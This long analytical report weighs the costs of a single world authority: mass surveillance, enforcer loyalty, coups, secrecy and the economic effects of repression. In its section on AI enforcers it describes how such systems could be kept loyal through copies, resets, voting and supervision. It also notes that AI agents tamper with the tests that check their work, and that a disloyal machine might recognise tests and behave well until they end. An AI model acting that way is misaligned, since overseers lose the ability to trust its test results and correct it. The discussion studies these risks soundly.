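Even one ten-minute check per person per year would cost more than twice as much as using the small model to read everything people say. If the system raised one alarm per person per week, the authority would need nearly as many staff as a worldwide Stasi, and checking the alarms would use up almost all of Bostrom's $140.

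A second check before the full investigation would help. If it cleared 99 percent of the 8.2 million innocent people, only 82,000 would face a full investigation. But it would help much less if the second reviewer saw the same misleading clip and made the same mistake. It could also clear some of the real plotters.

AI agents could do many of the ten-minute reviews, though people would still have to follow up in person. The agents' cost might also not fall as quickly as test results suggest. Zhu finds that the cost of a completed task has stopped falling because newer models use more tokens to reason about each task, which has outweighed the fall in token prices. Reviewing an ambiguous alarm tends to require more of this reasoning.

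Investigations would also harm the people investigated. If the authority held all 8.2 million for a year while it investigated them, the world would lose at least $115 billion in output, based on average output per head. The number of prisoners worldwide, now around 11 million, would rise by about three quarters.

An authority can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more real threats. If a single missed threat could destroy a city, the authority would probably accept many false alarms. It would spend more on investigating innocent people as the available weapons became more dangerous.

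### Watching only the dangerous things

An authority may not need to watch everyone. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a limited number of facilities can produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 1,300 sites to check that states do not divert such material to weapons. It spends somewhat less than $200 million a year from its regular budget on this work, or about 2 cents for each person in the world. Bostrom's panopticon, at $140 a person, would cost nearly 6,000 times as much.

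The agency's budget understates the cost of such monitoring, because states and plant operators pay for their own guards and record-keeping. The agency also depends on governments to let its inspectors in. But even a system that cost a hundred times the agency's budget would come to $20 billion, less than 2 percent of the cost of the panopticon.

In a broader example, the authority might put five inspectors in each of 100,000 laboratories, arms factories and chemical plants. At $100,000 a year per inspector, this would cost $50 billion a year, or about $6 for each person in the world. If ten million people worked at those sites and the system wrongly accused one in a thousand each year, there would be 10,000 wrongful investigations a year, compared with 8.2 million if it watched everyone.

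Narrow monitoring would also be enough to stop provinces from building armies, which is one of a singleton's main tasks. In the earlier example of a rearming province, detecting the build-up within one month instead of twelve would cut the cost of the reserve force by over $500 billion a year at market exchange rates. Spending $50 billion on factory inspectors would be well worth that saving, but spending $1,148 billion on tags would cost more than it saved.

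Narrow monitoring works only if the danger depends on something scarce. Bostrom's panopticon is meant for a case where the materials are available everywhere and the authority cannot quickly remove them, so it has to watch people instead. Similarly, inspecting arms factories cannot prevent a rebellion fought with rifles that people already own. An authority could combine the two approaches by inspecting dangerous sites and closely watching only those people it had a specific reason to suspect. That would cost more than inspections alone, but the extra cost would depend on the number of suspects rather than the world's population.

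### Would rival states do the same?

Independent states already watch their own people and could buy the same tags and software as a singleton, so only the surveillance a singleton would add should count as its cost. If states with half the world's people would adopt Bostrom's tags on their own, extending them to everyone else would cost a singleton $574 billion a year, about a quarter of the saving from an 80 percent cut in military spending.

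A single world authority would save a little by developing one monitoring system instead of many, but most of the cost comes from tags, chips and staff, which increase with the number of people watched. It would also no longer need to spy on foreign governments, but many states pay for much of that work out of their military budgets, so part of this saving is already counted under defence.

Rivalry can also increase surveillance at home, because governments look for foreign agents among their own people. The Stasi's counter-espionage department grew from about 250 staff in 1968 to 988 in 1982, largely to watch the Western diplomats, journalists and visitors who arrived as East Germany opened up. A single world authority would avoid that cost, but the department employed only about 1% of the Stasi's staff.

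## What does it cost to keep the enforcers loyal?

A world authority would depend on tens of millions of police, soldiers and inspectors with aims of their own. Some would misunderstand their orders, some would take bribes, and a few might try to seize power. In the ledger, agency cost means the waste from all this plus the spending needed to limit it. Rival states have the same problem, so the question is how much worse it would be in one very large organisation.

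### Orders that pass through many hands

Orders can get distorted even when everybody is honest. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, called this "control loss" and used it to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage or copy a drawing one after another. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's picture, and a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat. Williamson argued that reports going up a hierarchy and orders coming down degrade in the same way.

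His model, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set it out, reduces to one line if every layer loses the same share:

Share of the top's intentions carried out at the bottom = α^(n−1)

Here α is the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, and n is the number of levels, including the bottom one.

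Suppose a world authority had 40 million enforcers, or one for every 205 people, and one supervisor for every ten enforcers. It would need 4 million supervisors, who would need 400,000 supervisors of their own, and so on up to a single chief. That makes eight layers above the enforcers, so an order from the chief would be passed on eight times before it reached them.

| Share of intent that survives each layer | Share that reaches the enforcers | Enforcers needed to do the work of 40 million |
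|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 43 million |
| 95% | 66% | 60 million |
| 90% | 43% | 93 million |

The supervisors are a fairly small expense. The 4.4 million of them would add 11 percent to the staff and, even if pay rose by 30 percent at each layer, only about 15 percent to the wage bill. At the $28,000 a year assumed earlier for a full-time officer, they would cost $124 billion a year. Making up for the distortion at 95 percent would take another 20 million enforcers, at about $570 billion a year.

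Most of that loss would occur even with separate states. If 200 equal states each had 200,000 enforcers, each state would need six layers. A single world authority would add only two, and if each layer passes on 95 percent of what it receives, those two reduce what reaches the enforcers by about a tenth. Hiring enough people to compensate would cost about $120 billion a year, or 5 percent of what the authority would save by cutting military spending by 80 percent. If each layer passes on only 90 percent, the extra cost would be about $260 billion. Control loss therefore adds to the cost of a larger force, but it grows slowly, because ten times as many enforcers need only one more layer.

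The authority could remove layers by giving each supervisor more subordinates. With twenty per supervisor, 40 million enforcers need six layers instead of eight. But supervisors would have less time for each subordinate, and if the share of an order that survives each layer fell from 95 to 93 percent, slightly less of it would reach the enforcers than before.

Economists have disputed whether errors have to accumulate like this. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that control loss does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when somebody is checking on them. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring can correct errors between levels. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, the second because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. That is true of copies, but an inspector can take the original order straight to a police station, and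 a law that everybody can read also skips the layers. The formula fits best where orders need judgement and local detail, as in much police work.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are more pessimistic than Williamson. They let the quality of communication vary over time in a computer simulation and conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. An organisation is uncontrollable in their sense when control has fallen so low that the people at the top no longer get the information they need to diagnose the problem. The simulation makes this conjecture plausible but does not prove it or show how long the process takes. States that have lasted for centuries suggest that it can be slow, or that reforms can reset it.

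Nobody has run an organisation on this scale. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* noted in about 2002 that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. Walmart now has about 2.1 million employees, a twentieth of the force in the example.

### Guards who can overthrow the ruler

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow them. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. According to Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), the military was involved in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008.

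McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual account leaves out an important point. A general who takes over a government also takes over its enemies, and has to defeat them to enjoy the prize. In their model, the general compares two payoffs:

Staying loyal: b × chance of beating the threat

Attempting a coup: (chance that the coup succeeds × chance of beating the threat) − c

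In the model, b is the general's benefit from the present order, as a share of the value of ruling, and c is the cost of attempting a coup. A force of strength S beats one of strength T with probability S/(S+T). The army's strength is the general's competence multiplied by the army's resources, and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. The threat can be any danger from outside the government, including rebels, so the model also applies to a single world authority.

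McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with b = 0.25, c = 0.30 and a general sixteen times as competent as the ruler. Their equations then give these results:

| Strength of the threat | Army the ruler would like | Strongest army that stays loyal | Chance of beating the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50% |

A ruler who faces a large threat can safely have as strong an army as she wants, because the general would rather not inherit the war. If the threat is small, a strong army would be tempted to take over, so she has to keep it weaker than she would like. With a threat of 1, this lowers her chance of winning from 75 to 69 percent, but she is still safer than a ruler who faces a threat of 4. A singleton that had only rebels to fight would therefore lose some of the help that enemies give in keeping the army loyal, but would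 gain more from not having those enemies.

The ruler could also pay for a counterweight to the army. In the same example, strengthening her own guards from 1 to about 1.6 would keep an army of 3 loyal. McMahon and Slantchev assume that such guards are no use against outside threats, which would make the whole expense an agency cost. If a singleton's residual force cost a fifth of today's military spending, a counterweight a fifth as large as that force would cost about $115 billion a year. Buying loyalty with higher pay and privileges is mostly a transfer, though officers would put effort into competing for the best posts.

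In the model, the ruler risks a coup only when the general knows more than she does about how large the threat is. If she expects a large threat, she gives the army enough to fight it, and if the threat is actually small, the general uses the army against her. If she expects a small threat and is wrong, the army is loyal but too weak. McMahon and Slantchev expect disagreements about the threat to grow in peacetime, when there is no fighting to show how strong the enemy is. They therefore predict that coups become more likely the longer peace lasts, which fits two statistical studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises.

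On this argument, a singleton's risk of a coup could rise over time, because it would have no foreign wars and would depend on its own security chiefs to tell it how dangerous the remaining rebels were. But Rome fits the theory badly. Between AD 235 and 284, when Persians and Goths were attacking the empire, more than twenty emperors ruled, and their own soldiers killed most of them. Many usurpers commanded armies on the threatened frontiers. Outside enemies may keep a single army loyal, but defending against them can also give several generals the means to fight one another.

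Coups count as an added cost only if a singleton would suffer more from them than rival states do. McMahon and Slantchev cite 260 coups that removed leaders between 1919 and 2004, or about three a year. With an average of perhaps 110 independent states over the period, that is about one coup per state every 36 years. If a coup costs 5 percent of a state's annual output, many states that each have one every 36 years together lose the same average amount as one world state that has them equally often, but the world state's loss would come all at once.

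### What soldiers charge for repression

Governments that need soldiers to act against their own people have a harder time keeping them loyal. Svolik, in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, points out that police and security agencies handle everyday repression but lack the numbers and equipment to stop an uprising of several tens of thousands of people. Only the army can do that, and the weapons and privileges that let soldiers defeat the opposition also let them defy the government.

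Svolik finds that relations between rulers and soldiers take one of three forms, depending on how much the ruler needs the army:

- Under perfect political control, the army stays weak and out of politics. Tunisia's presidents accepted this, and when the uprising of 2010 overwhelmed the police, the army chief refused to help and President Ben Ali fled.
- In brinkmanship, soldiers threaten to intervene and governments test whether they mean it. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif forced out one army chief in 1998, tried to dismiss the next in 1999, and lost power in a coup.
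- Under military tutelage, the government gives the army whatever it demands. Cuba's president criticised the military budget in 1936 and vetoed a bill that the army wanted, and Congress removed him to avoid a coup.

Military intervention should therefore be most likely when the threat from the public is moderate. A government facing little threat does not need its soldiers, and one facing a great threat concedes so much to them that they have no reason to intervene. Svolik (2013) reports in *Contracting on Violence* that data on many countries support this.

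A widely accepted singleton could keep its soldiers weak, but one that many regions resented would have to bargain with its soldiers, which can cost more than their pay. In Egypt and Syria, the armed forces have run their own businesses, which Svolik compares to the money Roman emperors gave their guards. Gifts of money are transfers, but a factory that an army protects from competition may also waste labour and materials.

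Paying for repression does buy obedience. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization*, which covers 157 uprisings between 1945 and 2013, finds that politically powerful militaries were far more likely to repress pro-democracy uprisings and less likely to suffer defections. They were also more likely to stage coups against the democracies that followed.

Secret police can exploit a ruler without staging a coup. Dragu and Przeworski (2019), in *Preventive Repression*, distinguish between security agents exerting political influence at the ruler's expense and making money through corruption. They conclude that opportunities for corruption distort the agents' incentives to prevent threats, which makes the ruler less likely to survive. An officer who can take bribes from a plotter has less reason to report the plot. A singleton that watched everyone would give its officers a lot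 of information to sell.

### Loyal ministers or able ones?

Some rulers protect themselves by appointing mediocre ministers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011). Able ministers are riskier to employ because they can better judge which plotters are likely to win, and so when they would gain by betraying the ruler. The ruler can promise rewards for loyalty, but these are worth something only if the ruler survives, which is in doubt when a strong plotter appears. Vulnerable dictators therefore have the most reason to appoint less competent ministers.

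McMahon and Slantchev disagree. In their model, competence and resources can substitute for each other, and only resources cost the ruler money, so she should hire the ablest general and give him a smaller budget. They tested this on Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where the war with Iran had shown which commanders were competent. If rulers tolerate able generals only in an emergency, Saddam should have removed them once the war ended in 1988. Of 27 senior commanders from the last two years of the war, 11 kept their positions and 8 were promoted. Two died, two retired, and the fate of four is unknown.

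This evidence covers only one regime, for two or three years after a war. It shows that a fearful dictator can keep able generals, but many of the loyalists Saddam had appointed before the war performed badly, and only defeats exposed them. A singleton would have no foreign wars to expose bad commanders.

Another reason to fear able soldiers, Paine (2022) suggests, is that a competent army often survives a change of regime and so may not defend the old one. An army can be disloyal by staying in its barracks, as Tunisia's did.

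Choosing mediocre commanders for their loyalty could be expensive. In McMahon and Slantchev's formula, a commander who is half as competent needs twice the resources for the same chance of success. A residual force that would cost $577 billion a year under able commanders, about a fifth of today's military spending, would then cost $1,155 billion. This is an extreme case, since staff officers and training can make up for a poor commander. Rival states also promote loyal mediocrities, but they risk losing a war by doing so, which puts them under more pressure than a singleton to correct the mistake.

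### Tax collectors in Qing China

Sng (2011), in *Size and Dynastic Decline*, argues that imperial China's size weakened the state by making civilian officials hard to control. An emperor who expected to rule for decades had reason not to overtax his subjects, because ruined farmers pay less and may rebel. Local officials lacked that incentive because their postings were short. The emperor could not stop them from extorting money, so he kept taxes low enough for people to bear both the tax and the extortion.

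Distance made officials hard to supervise. When rebels captured Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to reach Beijing, about 1,000 kilometres away. An urgent report between Beijing and Shanghai took ten days. Local conditions also varied so much that the court had to let officials adapt its policies. This meant it could not easily tell adaptation from corruption.

Sng tests the argument with tax records and the location of county governments. Regions near Beijing paid significantly more land tax per head than distant ones and had more counties for a given area, even after allowing for other regional differences. The state was therefore weaker and more thinly spread further from the capital.

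Growth did not help, because a richer countryside gave officials more to steal. China's population rose from under 150 million in 1650 to over 400 million in 1850, yet tax revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then declined. In the second half of that century, the government cut its spending on public goods, which had included granaries against famine and flood control in the north. These cuts came before the rebellions and foreign attacks that historians often blame for the government's decline.

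Sng and Moriguchi compare China with Japan, a much smaller country that also had an authoritarian government. The Chinese state taxed less and provided fewer local public goods per head. Tokugawa Japan's revenue rose with its population, while Qing China's revenue shrank after 1750 even as its population grew.

These findings weaken some of the evidence that unity saved resources. Ko and colleagues saw China's low taxes as a benefit of having no rival states to fight, but if Sng is right, taxes were low partly because the emperor could not control the people who collected them. Sng cites an estimate that corruption equalled 22 percent of China's agricultural output in 1873. Official taxes in 1750 were 6 percent of bare subsistence. The figures are more than a century apart and use different measures, but they suggest that unofficial payments may have been several times as large as official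 taxes.

The money that officials took was a transfer. The real losses, which nobody has totalled, came from famines and floods that better-funded granaries and dykes would have prevented, from work that farmers did not do because officials would have taken the proceeds, and later from disorder.

A modern authority could send a message around the world in under a second, which would remove much of the problem of distance. Local variation would remain, and the world is more varied than Qing China was. Sng also limits the argument to dictatorships, because in other states the public can help monitor officials. A dictator who sets up an agency to watch officials has to watch that agency too.

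### Accounting for secrets in the Soviet Union

The Soviet government could reach its officials by telephone, but it created a different burden by keeping so much secret, even from its own staff. The economic historian Mark Harrison measured part of this burden using the Lithuanian archives of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Officials had to register every secret document, record who held it, check for it in regular inventories and certify its destruction. The registers were secret too, so they also had to be accounted for. In *Accounting for Secrets* (2013) and the book *Secret Leviathan* (2023), Harrison estimates that such work made up about a third of the Lithuanian KGB's paperwork.

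Harrison also studied the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced labour camps. When the government tightened its secrecy rules in the late 1940s, camp locations became closely guarded state secrets. The camps still had to buy supplies, sell goods and use banks, and they could hardly do so without telling people where they were. Officials spent years working around the problem and eventually came to treat it as normal.

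Harrison argues that secrecy helped the regime survive but made it less capable. Officials put off decisions because they feared punishment for disclosing information, and leaders lacked information that their subordinates could not share. The paperwork that secrecy required is the only part of this burden he could easily count, and it was probably the smaller part.

A secret police force handles more secrets than a transport ministry, so a third of paperwork is too high a share for a whole government. Suppose the 40 million enforcers spent 30 percent of their time on paperwork, and a third of that on accounting for secrets. The accounting would take up a tenth of their working time, at a cost of $112 billion a year. A singleton would have no foreign spies to fear, but it would still want to hide its informers and methods from rebels, and its leaders might want to hide their disputes from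 the public.

### Enforcers that can be copied

Most of these costs arise because human enforcers have aims of their own and have to learn their orders from one another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove both problems. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They mainly ask whether an institution could use AGI to pursue the same goals for millions of years. They think it probably could, but they don't predict that this will happen.

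Many states have fallen because essential supporters, such as the army, launched a coup or let one succeed. If AI systems that shared a world authority's goals did every essential job, such supporters would no longer exist. People outside the government could still rebel, but they would face a force that did not change sides.

Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways to keep such systems loyal:

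- The institution could store its goals in a digital mind and consult a fresh copy whenever it was unsure what those goals required. Copies in many places would survive any local disaster.
- It could often reset its AI systems to a state that it had already tested, so that they had little time to develop other aims.
- It could give the same decision to several systems with slightly different experience and follow the majority.
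- Systems that had learned little on the job could supervise those that had learned a lot, and veto anything dangerous.

Copying would almost eliminate Williamson's control loss. The authority could send an order directly to every machine. Even if the order passed through eight layers and each preserved 99.9 percent of it, over 99 percent would arrive. Copies would also interpret the order in much the same way, unlike people from a hundred countries.

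Random hardware faults would not be a serious obstacle, even in a very long calculation. Engineers can protect a calculation by running each step on several machines and using the most common answer. If the calculation has w steps, the protected version needs a number proportional to w log w. Going from 10^20 steps to 10^30 makes the original calculation ten billion times longer, but the log w factor added by protection grows by only half.

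However, that result covers only hardware faults, not whether the program has the right goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction cannot prevent changes that arise when a machine processes data correctly. For example, an AI system might come to interpret its goals differently as it learns about the world, even if its memory has no errors.

Majority voting has a similar limit. If each copy independently makes the wrong decision 1 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. But if one case in 200 misleads every copy in the same way, adding copies cannot bring the error rate below 0.5 percent. Copies of one model are likely to be misled by the same cases.

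Shared flaws would matter most in a coup. Human plotters have to find one another in secret and persuade units that were not part of the plan. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that this difficulty may help explain why the huge armies of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea stayed out of politics. Identical machines might all turn against the authority in the same circumstances without conspiring. The authority could reduce this risk by using several different designs to check one another, but it would then have to develop and test each of them.

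### How reliable would AI enforcers be?

AI enforcers would replace the problem of keeping officials loyal with the unsolved problem of aligning AI, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues concede that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans.

AI agents sometimes cheat on their tasks, for example by tampering with the tests meant to check their work. The harm would depend on how often they cheated. Suppose one model cheats on 1 percent of its orders and another on 50 percent. If orders passed through eight layers and went wrong at those rates at each layer, about 92 percent would arrive intact with the first model and fewer than 1 percent with the second.

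An authority could measure the real rate only in tests, whose results may not carry over to police work, and cheating on a task is very different from joining a coup. But even the lower rate would matter on a large scale. If 40 million AI enforcers each made 1,000 decisions a year and cheated in 1 percent of them, they would cheat 400 million times a year. Reviewers who caught 99 percent of these cases would still miss 4 million.

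Finnveden and colleagues also hope to read a machine's aims directly, since supervisors can record everything that happens inside it. After much work, a team at the AI company OpenAI came to understand a small part of one neural network in great detail. People could not do that for every part of a large network, but Finnveden and colleagues think AI tools might. An authority that replaced its police with machines before such tools were reliable would rely on the machines' behaviour in tests, and a disloyal machine that could recognise a test would behave well until the test ended.

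### Can a singleton afford to be slow?

Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version of the alignment problem. Its AI systems would not have to be more capable than people, and they could be less efficient than other AI systems because the institution could stop anyone from using those. It could therefore spend a lot of time and money on understanding each system before trusting it. Small differences between its goals and the systems' goals might be tolerable, since a system that enforces a ban on terrible weapons can be wrong about unusual cases as long as it stops the obvious ones.

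Judging by the prices they cite, the authority probably could afford a good deal of checking. In 2022, eight high-end chips rented for about $10 an hour, and together they probably did at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. If rental prices have since fallen in line with Epoch AI's estimate for hardware, the same computing power now costs about $2 an hour, compared with nearly $16 an hour for a human enforcer paid $28,000 a year.

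| Force equal to 40 million full-time enforcers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Human enforcers, without supervisors | $1,120 billion |
| AI enforcers at $2 an hour | about $146 billion |
| AI enforcers, each with six others checking its work | about $1,020 billion |

So every machine could have six others checking it full time, and the force would still cost slightly less than the human one. The estimate leaves out the robots needed for arrests and patrols, and nobody knows exactly how much computing a machine would need to match a person. Supply might also be a problem, because even without checkers the force would need about 8 million of these eight-chip machines running day and night.

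Testing costs much less per copy when the copies are identical. An authority that spent $10 billion testing one design and then made 40 million copies would spend $250 per copy. But copies that learn on the job diverge, and the authority would have to retest them separately. Finnveden and colleagues grant that the more extreme tests, such as holding thousands of conversations with a copy or simulating years of its life, could be quite expensive. They suggest starting with cheap tests and using the expensive ones only on systems that give some reason for suspicion.

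Such tests and resets could also wrong the AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues note that doing the same to human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might have moral standing too. This report's comparison of resources does not count that harm or the wrong done to a jailed engineer.

Rival states could also employ AI soldiers and police, so they could save on wages too. But a singleton would have more time to test its machines. A state in an arms race might fall behind if it spent an extra year on testing, while a settled world authority could take ten. This advantage would come too late if the authority had to trust badly tested machines to win power. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if people deploy AGI widely before they have solved alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards.

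Keeping the enforcers loyal could also slow economic growth. Trusted machines might not understand what a more capable system was doing, so the authority might have to ban AI better than its own. If it was very afraid that new ideas would change its machines' goals, it could even halt technological progress. If such restrictions reduced world growth by one percentage point, the loss would be about $1,150 billion in the first year, or half of what an 80 percent cut in military spending would save, and it would roughly double in the second year. Restrictions on AI could therefore cost far more than the machines and all their checkers.

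Some people would also be needed, at least at first, to write the machines' goals, approve changes to them and guard the computers that send out orders. A few hundred such people would be much easier to pay and watch than 40 million enforcers, but any one of them might be able to do what once took an army. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about outside attacks is cybersecurity, because a successful hack could do more damage in a world with centralised power than in one with many separate systems.

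## What does suppressing dissent cost, and can consent avoid it?

Even if its police and soldiers obeyed every order, a world authority would still have to consider how those orders affected everyone else. A woman who fears an informer may stop criticising the government, as the government intends, but she may also stop reporting cracks in a bridge or give up a plan to start a company with a colleague she no longer trusts. The police budget includes the money spent on frightening her, but nobody records losses such as the company she didn't start.

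The budget cost is easier to estimate. China spends more than three times as much per person on internal security in Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang as in the rest of the country, which gives a rough idea of what a government pays to hold places it worries about. If regions with 10 percent of the world's people needed three times today's average spending per person, the world's internal security spending would rise by a fifth, or about $635 billion a year in purchasing-power dollars. That is a sixth of what the authority would save by cutting military spending by 80 percent. The authority could spend at this higher rate on nearly 60 percent of the world's people before it used up the saving.

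Lost output could use up the saving much sooner. Cutting military spending by 80 percent would save about 2 percent of world output, so a 2 percent fall in output from fear and censorship would cancel the saving. Only losses beyond the present ones count, because billions of people already live under governments that punish dissent.

### East Germany after the Stasi

The Stasi's effect on the economy outlasted the Stasi. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) followed East Germans for two decades after reunification in 1990, when people who had lived among many informers and those who had lived among few entered the same market economy. In the 1980s, informers who did the actual spying made up 0.38 percent of the population in the average county, and the share ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent across counties.

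The Stasi did not recruit informers at random, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched counties would be misleading. Across all counties, people in more heavily watched places actually trusted strangers slightly more. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a border between two of East Germany's administrative districts. The districts could not make their own laws, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its territory. Two adjoining counties with similar farms, factories and histories could therefore have different numbers of informers.

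A county might also have had more informers for some local reason, such as a troublesome factory. To rule these out, Lichter and colleagues used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the other counties in its district. They also found from records of the 1920s and 1930s that counties that later had more informers had not differed from their neighbours in unemployment, voter turnout or support for extreme parties.

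The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more spying, which is about 14 more informers per 10,000 people.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or about 5 percent |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
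| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Education | 0.28 years less |

People from heavily watched counties took less interest in politics as soon as the regime fell, but their incomes fell behind only in the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues conclude that the loss of trust came first and did economic damage later. Shorter education can account for about half of the income effect. The Stasi kept suspected dissidents out of universities, but that cannot fully explain the shorter education, because the effect was at least as large among the youngest adults, who could most easily have gone back to study after 1990.

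If East Germany had had no informers, the estimates imply that its workers would have earned about 17 percent more, which would account for up to about half of the income gap between East and West. This extrapolation is much less secure than the comparison between neighbouring counties, because every county had some informers. Comparing counties can also overstate the loss to a whole country. If an employer turns down a worker from a watched county and hires one from the next county, total output may barely change. The self-employment result is the weakest and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in two of the checks.

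Taken at face value, the income estimate implies that about one informer per 2,000 people would lower output by 2 percent. A world authority with an eighth as many informers per head as East Germany could therefore lose everything it saved on arms. If half of the measured effect was income moving from one county to another, it would take about one informer per 1,000 people to cause the same loss. Either way, most of the loss would come years after the spying began, so the authority's early accounts would understate it.

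There is less evidence about the effect on invention. The first version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), found that more spies led to fewer patents per head. That result came from a method that adjusted for permanent differences between counties, not from a comparison across borders. The 2019 version does not treat patents as a main outcome.

Electronic surveillance might do less damage. Lichter and colleagues expect it to harm trust between friends and neighbours less, since no friend has to do the reporting, though people could still lose trust in institutions. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American eavesdropping in 2013, many people told pollsters they had changed how they used phones and the internet. The wearable tags in Bostrom's panopticon would fall somewhere in between, because people would carry cameras around their friends without choosing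 to inform on them.

### Does democracy make countries richer?

East Germany was one small country, so we also compare output before and after dictatorships elsewhere became democracies. The comparison is indirect, because democracies and dictatorships differ in much more than how they treat dissent.

The best-known estimate, from *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), is that becoming a democracy raises GDP per head by about 20 percent in the long run. Dictatorships often fall during recessions, so new democracies tend to start out poor, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the slump to democracy. The paper therefore adjusts for each country's recent path of GDP and its permanent characteristics. A separate test uses regional waves of democratisation, on the reasoning that a country is more likely to become democratic when its neighbours do, whatever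 the state of its own economy. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, and that the full 20 percent gain takes about 25 years to appear.

Sampling error alone means the estimate could be anywhere from about 7 to 35 percent. According to *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026), roughly half of the countries in the data never switched between dictatorship and democracy, so all the evidence on the effect of switching comes from the other half. The same paper warns that if countries respond differently to worldwide trends such as new technology, methods that assume a common response will be biased however much data they use. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, Eberhardt relaxes that assumption and lets the effect of democracy vary between countries. He still finds a positive effect, but only about half as large, and shows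 that dropping a few observations can noticeably change the original results.

Another re-analysis of the same data, *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026), finds only weak effects on growth. But it follows countries for just ten years after they become democratic, and according to Acemoglu, most of the gain comes later. The Atlantic Council's *2025 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* put the gain at 8.8 percent after twenty years.

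*The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited* (Iwasaki, 2026) pools 1,841 estimates from 98 studies and finds an average correlation between democracy and economic growth of 0.02 to 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match. Journals seem to have favoured studies with positive results, but the correlation stays positive after corrections for this. Democracy therefore explains at most about a tenth of one percent of the differences in growth that other factors leave unexplained. Its effect could still be worth a lot of money, because growth varies enormously for other reasons and small advantages accumulate.

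*The Political U* (Campos, 2026) complicates the case against dictatorship. It extends Acemoglu's approach to 2024 and separates full dictatorships from hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian rule. Hybrid regimes are about 20 percent poorer than either democracies or full dictatorships. Earlier studies sorted countries into only two groups, so some of the harm they blamed on dictatorship may have come from hybrid regimes.

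Suppose that under a singleton, countries producing 60 percent of world output lost their democracy, and that the estimated long-run effects applied in reverse.

| Basis for the estimate | Effect on output per head | Loss of world output | Loss as a multiple of the saving on arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Democracy adds 20% | 10% | 5 |
| Eberhardt | Democracy adds about 10% | 5.5% | 2.7 |
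| Atlantic Council | Democracy adds 8.8% | 4.9% | 2.4 |
| Campos, if the singleton is a full dictatorship | Little difference | About 0 | About 0 |
| Campos, if the singleton is a hybrid regime | Hybrid rule takes away 20% | 12% | 6 |

If democracy adds even 3.5 percent to output, a world dictatorship would lose as much output as it saved on arms. The true effect is probably positive and closer to 10 percent than to 20, but it could be close to zero. The world has too few countries to measure a small effect reliably. Most switches to democracy took place in poor and middle-income countries, so nobody knows how much output a rich democracy would lose by becoming a dictatorship.

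### Can a repressive government keep innovating?

Some of China's spending on repression seems to have helped companies innovate. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with data on police contracts for facial recognition and the software the contractors produced.

Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether it worked by using weather conditions that make unrest more likely whatever the police have bought. Simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. The same weather conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition than where they had less. Similar technology bought by public bodies such as hospitals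 and schools had no such effect, so the result does not seem to reflect a general difference between richer and poorer places.

Police forces that bought more of the technology then hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went into skilled desk jobs. The technology therefore replaced some of the labour used for repression.

The contractors also benefited. Two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Many of these products were for ordinary commercial customers, and the firm was about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that access to government data is one reason. One contract required a system that could cover at least 30 million people, and a firm that trains software on data from such a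 system can use what it learns to build products for shops. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

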